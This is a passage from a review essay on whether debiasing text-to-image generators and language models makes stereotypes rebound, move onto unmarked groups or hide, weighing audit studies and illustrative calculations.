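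A stereotype could also come back stronger after its correction is removed. Shen and colleagues stored their gender and race corrections in a small set of extra weights, which a developer could detach. Someone might download such a model, train it on a drawing style and then remove the correction, perhaps to replace it with a newer one. If the weights learned in that training counteracted the correction, the model could then draw more male chief executives than one that never had the correction. Nobody seems to have tested this.

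## Do negative attributes move to unmarked groups?

There is no direct evidence that negative attributes move to unmarked groups. If a developer makes a generator draw fewer Black criminals, it will draw more white ones, but only because the shares for a prompt add up to 100%. A stronger claim is that white people or men also start to look more threatening, poor or incompetent in ordinary pictures. Testing this requires comparing a debiased generator with a never-debiased control, and no published study appears to have done so for these attributes. Audits show that some generators draw mostly white men for words such as "cruel" or "disgusted", but this could have causes other than suppression.

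### Shares and rates

Suppose debiasing lowers the share of darker-skinned people for the prompt "a criminal" from 80% to 50%. If every picture shows one person and the tester sorts people into two groups, then

P(darker-skinned | "a criminal") + P(lighter-skinned | "a criminal") = 1

Here P means probability and the vertical bar means "given". The share of lighter-skinned people has to rise from 20% to 50%, whatever method the developer uses.

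True displacement concerns a different probability:

P(looks threatening | white man, neutral prompt)

A neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a white man", mentions nothing negative. Arithmetic can't explain why negative attributes would appear more often in images from neutral prompts than they do in the control. The numbers below are invented.

| Measure | Control | Debiased, only shares change | Debiased, true displacement |
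|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned people for "a criminal" | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Lighter-skinned people for "a criminal" | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Threatening-looking people for "a photo of a white man" | 5% | 5% | 9% |

A tester who only checks pictures of criminals can't tell the last two columns apart. By the earlier formula for rebound, detecting a rise from 5% to 9% would take about 630 pictures per model. The tester would also have to decide which features count as threatening, such as an angry expression, a weapon or a dark alley.

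Some corrections can't cause true displacement. A rewriter that adds "white" to some prompts for criminals doesn't change the prompt "a photo of a white man", so the generator draws the same kind of picture as before. Fine-tuning and model editing could cause displacement because they change weights that many prompts share. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on occupations, its paintings of women changed too. Fine-tuning a model to draw more white criminals might likewise make the white men it draws for other prompts look more criminal, but this is speculation.

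### When only the mix of pictures changes

White people can also become more closely associated with crime across a collection of pictures, even if no individual white person looks different. For example, a website might need 100 pictures of criminals and 900 of professionals. The original model depicts 20% of the criminals and 80% of the professionals as lighter-skinned.

| Correction | Lighter-skinned criminals | Lighter-skinned professionals | Criminals among all lighter-skinned people |
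|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |
| Both prompts set to 50% | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| Criminals set to 50%, professionals overcorrected to 10% | 50 | 90 | 36% |

In the second row, the increase to 10% is fair, since criminals make up 10% of the collection and the figure for darker-skinned people falls from 31% to 10% too. In the third row, more than a third of the lighter-skinned people on the website are shown as criminals. Visitors could reasonably object to that, although the generator hasn't changed how it draws a white man.

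Something like the third row could happen in practice. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Grok-2 Image often drew mostly white chief executives, software engineers and teachers by default, but the prompts that made it overcorrect left few or no white people in several occupations. The study didn't test negative roles, so it can't show who the model would have drawn as a criminal.

Developers may also have good reasons to correct favourable roles more than unfavourable ones. Peinl (2025) argues in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* that diversity should not mean showing more women in criminal scenarios than statistics support, and notes that women are only 5.6% of prisoners in Germany. If a developer follows this advice and also balances the professions, a larger proportion of the men the generator shows will be criminals.

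### Who appears as a criminal or a poor person

Audits of open models mostly find marked groups in negative roles. In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) used SDXL to make portraits for 40 social roles. They combined the portraits for each role into one composite face by aligning the faces and taking the median colour of each pixel. Software then estimated each composite's gender, emotion and skin tone, with skin tone rated from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

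The composites for "convict", "felon", "drug dealer", "gang member", "inmate" and "prisoner" all looked male and had skin tones of 8 or 9, compared with 5 to 7 for white-collar roles. SDXL was mostly following its usual default in making them male, since 34 of the 40 composites looked male, including the judge and the professor. These results are therefore weak evidence that negative attributes moved to men, an unmarked group.

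Ding and colleagues also report a strong correlation between darker skin in the composites and the software's predicted probability of anger, but their figures can't separate the effect of skin tone from that of the role. The average probability was 61% for the six criminals, 27% for the six other composites with a skin tone of 8 or more, and 7% for the remaining 28. The middle group included a refugee, a deportee and a homeless person, whom a generator might draw as unhappy whatever their skin tone. The street vendor was as dark as most of the criminals but scored 0.1%. A better test would keep the role the same and vary only the skin tone named in the prompt.

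*Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) reports a similar split between race and gender. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1 both drew Middle Eastern people in more than 90% of pictures of a terrorist. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, 87% of the people doing something negative were men. The paper doesn't compare either result with a debiased version, so the 87% figure shows an existing stereotype of an unmarked group, not one that suppression moved there.

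The best evidence on how negative traits change over time comes from *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), which compared three versions of Stable Diffusion. Between versions, some negative traits moved from one non-white group to another, but almost never to white people. White people made up no more than about 2% of the pictures of a "poor person", although the average measure of racial imbalance fell slightly, from 0.170 to 0.154. This is only weak evidence against displacement onto white people, because the updates changed many things at once and were not a test of debiasing.

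Earlier models sometimes failed to show white people in these roles even on request. When Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "a white poor person", it produced images of people with darker skin and added features such as blue eyes. Anyone testing for displacement by naming a group therefore has to check that the people in the images look as requested. Otherwise, an apparent rise in images of poor white people could come from images of people who don't look white.

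In Peinl's experiment, a version of SDXL drew four Black faces for "thug", but four white men after the language model Mistral rewrote the prompt. ChatGPT's version of the prompt produced a woman in gang-style clothes, a biker, a masked graffiti artist and a hooded man in an alley. With only four pictures per version, we can't tell how one-sided Mistral's correction was. Even if its prompt produced white thugs only half the time on average, all four would be white about once in 16 tries. Peinl changed only the prompt, so ordinary pictures of white men would have stayed the same.

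### Arrogant, cruel and dishonest people

*Draw an Ugly Person* (Kwon, Yun and colleagues, 2025) explicitly suggests that suppression pushes negative attributes onto white men. The researchers asked ChatGPT for words associated with "ugly" and chose the 13 most frequent, among them "arrogant", "cruel", "dishonest" and "asymmetrical". In April 2025 they used these words, and an opposite for each, in prompts for ChatGPT, Grok, Midjourney and Gemini. A third set of prompts repeated the negative words but asked for the person "within the context of ugliness". This produced 624 pictures, 16 for each word and type of prompt.

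| Type of prompt | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Negative word | 14 people of colour in 208 pictures | Mostly men for most words |
| Negative word, in the context of ugliness | Only white people for "cruel", "intolerant" and "selfish" | Mostly men overall |
| Opposite, such as "kind" | White majority for 7 of 13 words | Mostly women for 7 of 13 words |

People also looked older when the prompt mentioned ugliness. Eleven of the 16 people drawn for "arrogant" were young adults, but only three were young adults when the prompt also mentioned ugliness. Almost all the people drawn for positive words were young adults.

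Kwon and colleagues offer two explanations. White men may be overrepresented in the training data, or developers may have trained the models to associate minorities with favourable traits, which left the negative ones associated with white men. The second explanation would be a kind of displacement, but the researchers could not test it because they had no uncorrected versions of these generators.

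The same results could come from an uneven correction. Suppose an uncorrected generator draws white people in 90% of pictures of both cruel and kind people. If the developer diversifies only the pictures of kind people, their white share might fall to 50% while the share for cruel people stays at 90%. The pictures of cruel people would be unchanged, but the gap would make it look as if cruelty had moved to white people. If it had moved, the white share of cruel people would at least have risen above its starting figure, which nobody knows for these generators.

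Some of the words may also fit existing stereotypes of white men. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a study of language models, cites a theory from social psychology that people tend to see high-status groups as competent but cold. An arrogant or selfish white man would fit that stereotype, but a white drug dealer would not. This could help explain the apparent conflict between the white men in Kwon and colleagues' pictures and the darker-skinned criminals in SDXL's.

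The researchers labelled the pictures themselves, and race and age are often hard to judge. Possible labelling errors matter less here than the missing control, because the racial makeup of the people pictured differed greatly between negative and positive prompts.

### White faces for negative emotions

A similar pattern appears in open models that researchers run themselves, where no company's hidden rewriter can change the prompt. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 56,000 faces with eight such models, four Western and four Chinese. Each model made 1,000 faces for each of seven versions of the prompt "A photorealistic portrait of a [emotion] person, front-facing", one without an emotion and six with a different emotion each.

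| Measure, averaged over the eight models | No emotion | With an emotion |
|---|---|---|
| White | 49.0% | 81.4% (disgusted) |
| Asian | 26.3% | 2.1% (disgusted) |
| Male | 57.6% | 73.9% (sad), 73.3% (fearful) |
| Aged 40 to 59 | 7.5% | 53.8% (angry) |

All four negative emotions made the faces more often male, and generally whiter and older. Wei and colleagues think the models learned these links from captions and pictures in the training data. They validated the classifier on generated faces and found no errors that would explain the shifts. The models' developers may have made corrections during training, but the study gives no reason to think so. If ordinary training data can produce this pattern, the pictures Kwon and colleagues collected are weak evidence that suppression caused the pattern they found.

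Negativity may not be the whole explanation either. "Surprised", which can be pleasant or unpleasant, produced 79.5% men, a higher share than sadness or fear did.

These results are still each group's share of the people shown when a prompt asks for disgust. They don't measure how disgusted white people look when the prompt doesn't ask for it. The two measures can move in opposite directions, so these results don't contradict those of Ding and colleagues, who prompted for roles and then measured the emotion in each face.

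Wei and colleagues also report one measure as a rate within each group, the share of faces that a separate classifier gave its lowest attractiveness rating. Without an emotion in the prompt, that share was 2.8% for both white and non-white faces. Prompting for angry people raised it no more for white faces (14.7 percentage points) than for non-white faces (14.9).

In the audit by Alvero and colleagues, white faces received higher attractiveness scores. They would have received lower scores if displacement had been strong enough to reverse the usual ranking. A smaller displacement could still have narrowed the gap, but the audit couldn't detect that because it had no control.

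### Filtering that removed women

OpenAI ran the best-controlled comparison, which tested the filters that removed sexual and violent pictures from DALL-E 2's training data. It trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with identical settings, one on all the data and the other on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more images of men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men.

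OpenAI counted words in the captions to find out why. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%. The company suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the filters might also be biased against pictures of women.

That difference seems too small to explain the result for chief executives by itself. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen from 50% of the total to about 48%. The filters may have removed more of the pictures relevant to this prompt, or the model may have exaggerated a small imbalance. OpenAI does not say how many pictures its comparison used.

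To repair the damage, the company trained a classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered data, and gave each remaining image this weight:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 4 (0.8 / 0.2), so it counts four times as much in training. This gives more weight to the kinds of images that the filters had made rare. After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within 1% of their original values, and the model's images became much closer to those of the unfiltered version.

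None of this shows that the content the filters removed moved to images of men. The men that the filtered model added were chief executives, which isn't a negative role. Detecting displacement would require checking whether the remaining men looked more sexualised or violent than before, and OpenAI doesn't report doing that.

### How one correction affects another attribute

Correcting one attribute often changes others. When DeCoDi made the firefighters less white, for example, they also became older. In *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) measured this effect for gender, age, ethnicity, disability, body type, emotion, clothing and setting. They applied an existing correction method, ITI-GEN, to one attribute at a time for 26 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Most of the targeted biases shrank, but another attribute became more skewed in over 29% of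 cases. Some of these changes could be chance variation between samples of pictures.

They also propose a way to predict such side effects without debiasing the model. To estimate what correcting ethnicity would do to gender, for instance, they generate equal numbers of pictures for each ethnicity and combine them. A model that answers questions about pictures then labels each person's gender. The score, called intersectional sensitivity, is

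IS = (distance from the target before) − (distance from the target after)

Both distances run from 0 (a perfect match with the target mix) to 1 (a completely one-sided result). A negative score means correcting one attribute would make the other worse. Suppose 60% of the athletes a model generates are men, and balancing their ethnicities raises this to 80%. With a target of 50%, the distance rises from 0.2 to 0.6, so the score is −0.4.

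In one example from Shukla and colleagues, the model drew mostly men when asked for South Asian athletes, so drawing more South Asian people reduced the share of women (a score of −0.40). In another, showing librarians in more varied clothes also made their expressions more varied (a score of 0.31). For occupations, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 (1 would be a perfect match) with what happened when the researchers applied ITI-GEN.

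*BiasConnect* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, includes a case closer to displacement. When a generator depicted salespeople, varying their ethnicity diversified their clothing more than any other change tested, including asking for different clothes. Clothing can signal poverty or status, so changing who appears can also change how wealthy the people seem.

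However, the score can't measure displacement because it combines all groups. If white salespeople started to look poorer and Black salespeople richer, the overall mix of clothes could stay the same and the score would be zero. A proper test could use the researchers' labels for emotion, clothing and setting, but a tester would have to count them separately for each group and compare the counts with those from a model that was never debiased.

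Their examples also have a simpler explanation than displacement. The model already associated South Asian athletes with men, so when the correction showed more South Asian athletes, that association appeared in more images. The resulting stereotype was about the group the correction added, not the group it made less common.

*Artists' Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, by de Groote and Riccio, reports a user study in which ten artists used Stable Diffusion 3. Each chose a subject they expected the model to stereotype or censor, and could generate up to ten pictures. One artist asked for a female AI researcher and kept getting polished young white women. When she added "Japanese" to the prompt, it appeared to be dark outside the office window, which she linked to a stereotype about overwork in Japan.

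Another artist prompted a model for pictures of a café owner tired after a long shift, varying only her appearance or origin. The Gambian and Latin American women were unsmiling and focused on their work, while the blonde women often smiled and posed. The artist concluded that the model glamorised white people and associated the others with labour. But the prompt asked for a tired woman, so the unsmiling pictures were accurate, and the model departed from the prompt when it showed the blonde women smiling.

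De Groote and Riccio call these effects secondary biases. Avoiding one stereotype led to a stereotype of the newly named group. This resembles Geeraert's experiments, in which people applied a second group's own stereotype. The pictures of the unmarked group were still flattering. Each example rests on a few pictures, and the artists had looked for subjects likely to cause trouble, so the study can't show how common these effects are.

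### What language models refuse

Language models are only a loose analogy, because they can refuse to link a group with a trait, while an image generator that draws a person has to give that person some appearance. *Redirected, Not Removed* compared how often several language models refused to make negative and positive associations with social groups.

| Type of group | Refused a negative association | Refused a positive association |
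|---|---|---|
| Race | 13.6% | 3.4% |
| Political party | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Caste | 8.7% | 1.0% |

For example, the models sometimes refused to associate Chamars, a caste that has long faced discrimination in India, with the word "polluted", but they rarely refused to associate Brahmins, a high-status caste, with "pure". For social class and language, the two refusal rates were within about one percentage point of each other.

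The study interprets this as safety training that blocks open insults but leaves privilege intact. If image generators behaved similarly, a correction could remove negative portrayals of a marked group and leave favourable ones of the unmarked group unchanged, without shifting negative attributes to the unmarked group. The refusal rates don't rule out displacement in language models, though, because they don't show which group a model would assign the negative word to if forced to choose.

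## Where do human and model suppression differ?

A person who suppresses a thought has to keep doing it, whereas a developer usually debiases an image generator once, before anyone uses it. Niczyporuk counts an effort as thought suppression only if it happens when an unwanted thought has just intruded or is likely to. She excludes steps people take in advance to make the thought less likely, including psychotherapy. By her definition, a ban in the prompt is suppression but fine-tuning is closer to therapy, so the table treats them separately.

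| | Person suppressing a stereotype | Ban in a generator's prompt | Generator with debiased weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | An experimenter or the person | A user or developer, for each picture | A developer, once, in training |
| What checks for the unwanted content | An automatic process, in Wegner's theory | Nothing that anyone has identified | Nothing after training |
| What can run short | Attention | Perhaps the influence of one instruction among many words | Nothing comparable |
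| What counts as stopping | The person stops trying | Someone deletes the ban | Someone retrains the model or removes the correction |
| What remains afterwards | A thought that comes to mind more easily, or a weaker memory | Nothing in the weights | Changed weights and any associations the correction missed |
| Can motivation or reactance operate? | Yes | Only as an imitation of human text | No |

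### Checking for the stereotype

According to Wegner's ironic process theory, suppressed thoughts rebound because people automatically check for them, which keeps them easy to bring to mind. A fine-tuned image generator doesn't check for male chief executives, for example, each time someone requests a picture, so it lacks this cause of rebound. Shen and colleagues used a classifier to examine faces while debiasing Stable Diffusion, but the classifier isn't part of the finished model.

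Some corrections check for stereotypes while the generator is in use. Newer generators such as Qwen-Image use a language model to interpret the user's prompt, following a standing instruction called a system prompt. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) describe FairPro, which has the language model identify stereotypes the user's prompt might trigger and then write a system prompt to avoid them. They measured how uneven the pictures were in gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, on a scale from 0 (equal shares) to 1.

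| System prompt | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| None | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| FairPro without its self-audit | 0.823 | 0.816 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

FairPro's self-audit made the pictures less uneven, which is the opposite of what we would expect if looking for a stereotype strengthened it. This only partly tests Wegner's idea, because FairPro checks once, before drawing, while the process he described checks continuously.

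The fixed fairness instruction slightly increased the imbalance compared with the default, which counts as immediate enhancement. But the increases were only 0.021 and 0.015, and a similar instruction had the opposite effect on Stable Diffusion 3 in experiments by Fu and colleagues.

### A banned word stays in the prompt

The analogy with people is closer when the prompt itself contains a ban. Ramnauth and Scassellati, who found that a forbidden concept stays active inside a language model, also looked for signs that the model was monitoring it. They measured the model's attention to the words that named the concept. On average, those words received slightly less attention after a ban than after a request. They received about as much when the ban concerned something else.

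A few attention heads went against the average, most strongly one in layer 14. These heads could be acting as a monitor, but the researchers picked them out by comparing bans with requests, so they may respond to any ban. A simpler explanation for why the concept stays active is that the prompt still contains its name or description. A prompt rewriter can remove that text, whereas people have to keep in mind what they are avoiding.

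Naming a group in a ban doesn't always strengthen a stereotype. *BiasMap* (Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts for 20 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 100 pictures each. Adding "not male, not female" reduced the average gap between the shares of men and women from 0.59 to 0.38. In the average occupation, the more common gender's share therefore fell from about 80% of pictures to 69%. But the prompt named both genders, so the word "female" could have added women despite the "not". The result doesn't show what would happen if a prompt banned only men.

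### What could play the role of cognitive load?

People find it harder to suppress a thought while memorising a long number. A diffusion model has no such competing task, because it performs the same number of steps for each picture however busy the computer is.

A detailed prompt is the most plausible equivalent of cognitive load in an image generator, and some corrections do weaken when prompts get more detailed. *How Bias Binds* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) compared plain occupation prompts with prompts that added a detail, such as "an assistant wearing a pink hat". One correction tested, SelfDisc, steers Stable Diffusion 1.5 by changing its internal activity. The table shows gender imbalance, where 0 means equal shares.

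| Occupation | Plain prompt: original | Plain prompt: corrected | Added detail: original | Added detail: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Secretary | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Nurse | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Average of all occupations | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

For mechanics, the correction worked far better on the plain prompt than on the detailed one. Limited capacity may not be the reason, since the added words have their own associations. In CLIP, for example, "pink" is strongly associated with pictures of women. A tester could separate the two explanations by adding equally long details with no link to gender. If the correction still weakened, the comparison with cognitive load would be more convincing.

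The corrected model was more imbalanced than the original for secretaries and nurses on the same detailed prompts. This would be rebound in the looser sense, on prompts outside the correction's range, if the imbalance stayed in the same direction, but the score doesn't show which gender was more common. The difference for secretaries is small. If the score is the gap between the shares of men and women, it amounts to 84% against 88%, which could be chance with 200 pictures. The difference for nurses is too large for that, but SelfDisc hadn't reduced the imbalance for nurses on the plain prompt either, so there was no successful suppression to rebound from.

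Mann and colleagues used distracting text as cognitive load for language models. The extra text also puts more distance between the ban and the point where they measured its effect, which doesn't happen when a person memorises digits. That distance alone could weaken the ban's effect on a language model, without any shortage of attention in the human sense.

### What remains after the correction stops

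Once a ban is deleted from an image prompt, it leaves no trace in the model's weights. In a chat assistant, though, the ban may still affect later pictures, because earlier messages can stay in the conversation. If a user bans horses and then lifts the ban, the text guiding the next picture may contain the word "horse" twice. Horses might then appear more often than in a conversation that never mentioned them. This would meet the definition of rebound, but the repeated word alone could explain it.

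Debiasing does leave a trace in the model's weights, and the most serious objection to the argument so far is that the stereotype may survive in the weights left unchanged. Unified Concept Editing, for example, changes only the layers that connect the prompt to the picture. Links between "CEO" and men may survive elsewhere in the model, and later training could expose them. This predicts relapse rather than rebound, because the surviving links were already in the original model and uncovering them can restore the stereotype only to its earlier level. For it to go higher, something must have strengthened those links in the meantime. Training with the suppressing weights attached did this in the sneaker experiment by Kim, Choi and colleagues, because it taught the model to counteract those weights.

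*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* provides evidence that such links survive. Plitsis and colleagues compared the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 with two debiased versions, one fine-tuned using Shen and colleagues' method and one corrected with DiffLens. The table shows the share of men in images generated from three sets of prompts that did not state a gender.

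| Prompts | Original | Fine-tuned | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard occupation prompts | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Written by a language model to favour men | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| Found by searching each model for male-biased prompts | 91% | 76% | 67% |

The fine-tuned model looks balanced on the standard prompts, but it still drew mostly men when a prompt hinted at them. The original's 53% is misleading, because it averages occupations that lean towards men with others that lean towards women. In all three rows, both debiased models drew fewer men than the original, so the bias was hidden but had not grown. (The last row compares different prompts for each model, so it is a weaker test of this than the second.)

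### Replacing a stereotype

Most corrections for gender and race give the generator something to draw instead. This is less like suppression alone than like focused distraction, in which students thought of a red Volkswagen instead of a white bear. It also resembles Blair and Banaji's counter-stereotype experiment. Niczyporuk notes that when people replace a thought in memory experiments, competition between the old and new thoughts can explain the forgetting. Fine-tuning plausibly works similarly, by making "CEO" lead to a woman's face as readily as to a man's.

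The new association can carry over to prompts outside the training set. For example, Shen and colleagues report that their correction reduced the gender gap for the prompt "student with globe" from 0.23 to 0.04.

The comparison is imperfect, because a balanced generator should still draw men half the time. A generator may also fail to draw a requested replacement when the old association is strong. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for and against stereotypes in current generators, using 1,831 sets of three prompts. Where its default was strongest, Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for its opposite. These generators had not been debiased, so the result doesn't show what training towards a target mix would achieve.

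### Can a generator resent a ban?

Reactance requires people to value the freedom to do what a rule forbids. Förster and Liberman's explanation requires people to notice their own failures and draw conclusions about what they want. A diffusion model does neither. It starts each picture from fresh noise and has no record of how often its earlier pictures showed a man.

A language model that interprets prompts complicates this slightly, because it has learned from text in which people resent and defy rules, and it could imitate them. A simple check, based on Wallaert and colleagues' experiment, is to add permission to fail to the ban. Nobody seems to have tried this on an image generator. Even if it worked, the reason might be that the extra words changed the instruction's meaning, with no motive involved.

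### How a correction can hide a bias

A correction can leave a bias hidden without any ironic process:

1. A model learns to link a group with a trait through several cues, such as the group's name, its dialect or typical clothing.
2. Developers correct the cues they test, usually the name.
3. The correction takes effect when those cues appear in a prompt.
4. Other cues still activate the original link.
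5. Tests that use the name show little bias, although the rest of it remains.

The best-known evidence comes from language models. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models short texts in African American English or Standardized American English that never mentioned race, and asked what the writers were like. In hypothetical trials where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standardized American English.

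To see whether alignment helped, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. They rated how favourable each model's stereotypes were, from −2 to 2. When the question named African Americans, the score rose from 0.22 to 1.05. When only the dialect signalled race, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change well within chance. They rightly conclude that human feedback widens the gap between overt and covert prejudice. The gap grew because overt prejudice fell while covert prejudice stayed about the same, so this was neither rebound nor immediate enhancement.

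Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, report an actual increase. They wrote 9,232 prompts to compare the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 before and after alignment. In some prompts, they asked the model directly whether it agreed that "black" was related to, for example, a revolver. In others, they asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". An unbiased model would pair "black" with the negative word half the time.

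| Share of biased answers | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Pairing task | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Sun and colleagues argue that the aligned model treats "black" and "white" as colours when the context is ambiguous, so its safeguards against racial bias don't take effect. When they replaced these words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, only 38.5% of pairings were biased.

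They looked for the cause in the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version. They copied its internal activity for "black" and "white" into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour, and calculated

race-blind score = ΔP(colour) − ΔP(race)

Here ΔP is the change in the probability of each answer. A positive score means the copied activity pointed more towards colour. The score was 0.188 in the aligned model and −0.022 in the unaligned one. Replacing the activity for the two words with activity from a prompt explicitly about race reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated the words as racial reduced them to about 42%.

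This is nearly the reverse of what ironic process theory describes, because the idea of race was not active enough, and making it more active reduced the bias.

The finding has several weaknesses. Alignment also teaches a model to follow instructions, so the aligned model may have done the pairing task more consistently. The right control would be a model with the same training except for the part that targets bias. The word "black" also has negative meanings unrelated to race, and Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. The result with names suggests that the racial stereotype had not grown stronger. The search for a cause used the smaller aligned model, which still gave biased answers to 61.1% of direct questions. Since alignment was still in force, the increase would at most be immediate enhancement, not rebound.

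Newer language models show the same split between names and dialect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5. On average, they were 3.1 percentage points more likely to call someone hireable if an otherwise identical text used a Black name instead of a white one. They were 30.5 points less likely to do so if the text was in African American English instead of standard English. Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected for names, which auditors can easily check, and mostly didn't address dialect. This fits the five steps, but the study didn't test the models as they were before alignment.

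The bias against dialect may have a simpler cause, which is that models have seen too little African American English to handle it well. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that data filters remove a disproportionate amount of the dialect, which makes up at most 0.18% of documents in major training datasets. That can't be the whole explanation, since Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models processed the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

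### Has anyone found this in image generators?

Dialect in a prompt affects the mix of skin tones in the pictures. *DrawL* (2024) showed this by comparing 1,821 prompts that didn't describe anyone's appearance with versions that added a grammatical feature of African American English. A generator can therefore respond to race without the prompt naming it, but darker skin isn't a negative attribute, and the study didn't compare models before and after debiasing.

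*BiasMap* is the closest parallel to the language-model studies. Chakraborty and colleagues mapped the parts of a picture most influenced by a gender word and the parts most influenced by the occupation. They measured overlap as the area the two maps shared divided by the total area they covered, so 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical maps. A method called Fair Diffusion reduced the gender gap in the pictures from 0.59 to 0.14, but the overlap rose from 0.363 to 0.393. *BiasMap* concludes that balanced pictures can hide a link between gender and occupation inside the model.

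However, the overlap is a doubtful measure of a stereotype. The prompts asked for "the face of" a nurse or an architect, so both words should point to the face even in an unbiased model. Fair Diffusion also works by specifying a gender, which could increase the overlap by itself. The other three existing corrections tested, including Unified Concept Editing, reduced the gender gap and also slightly reduced the overlap.
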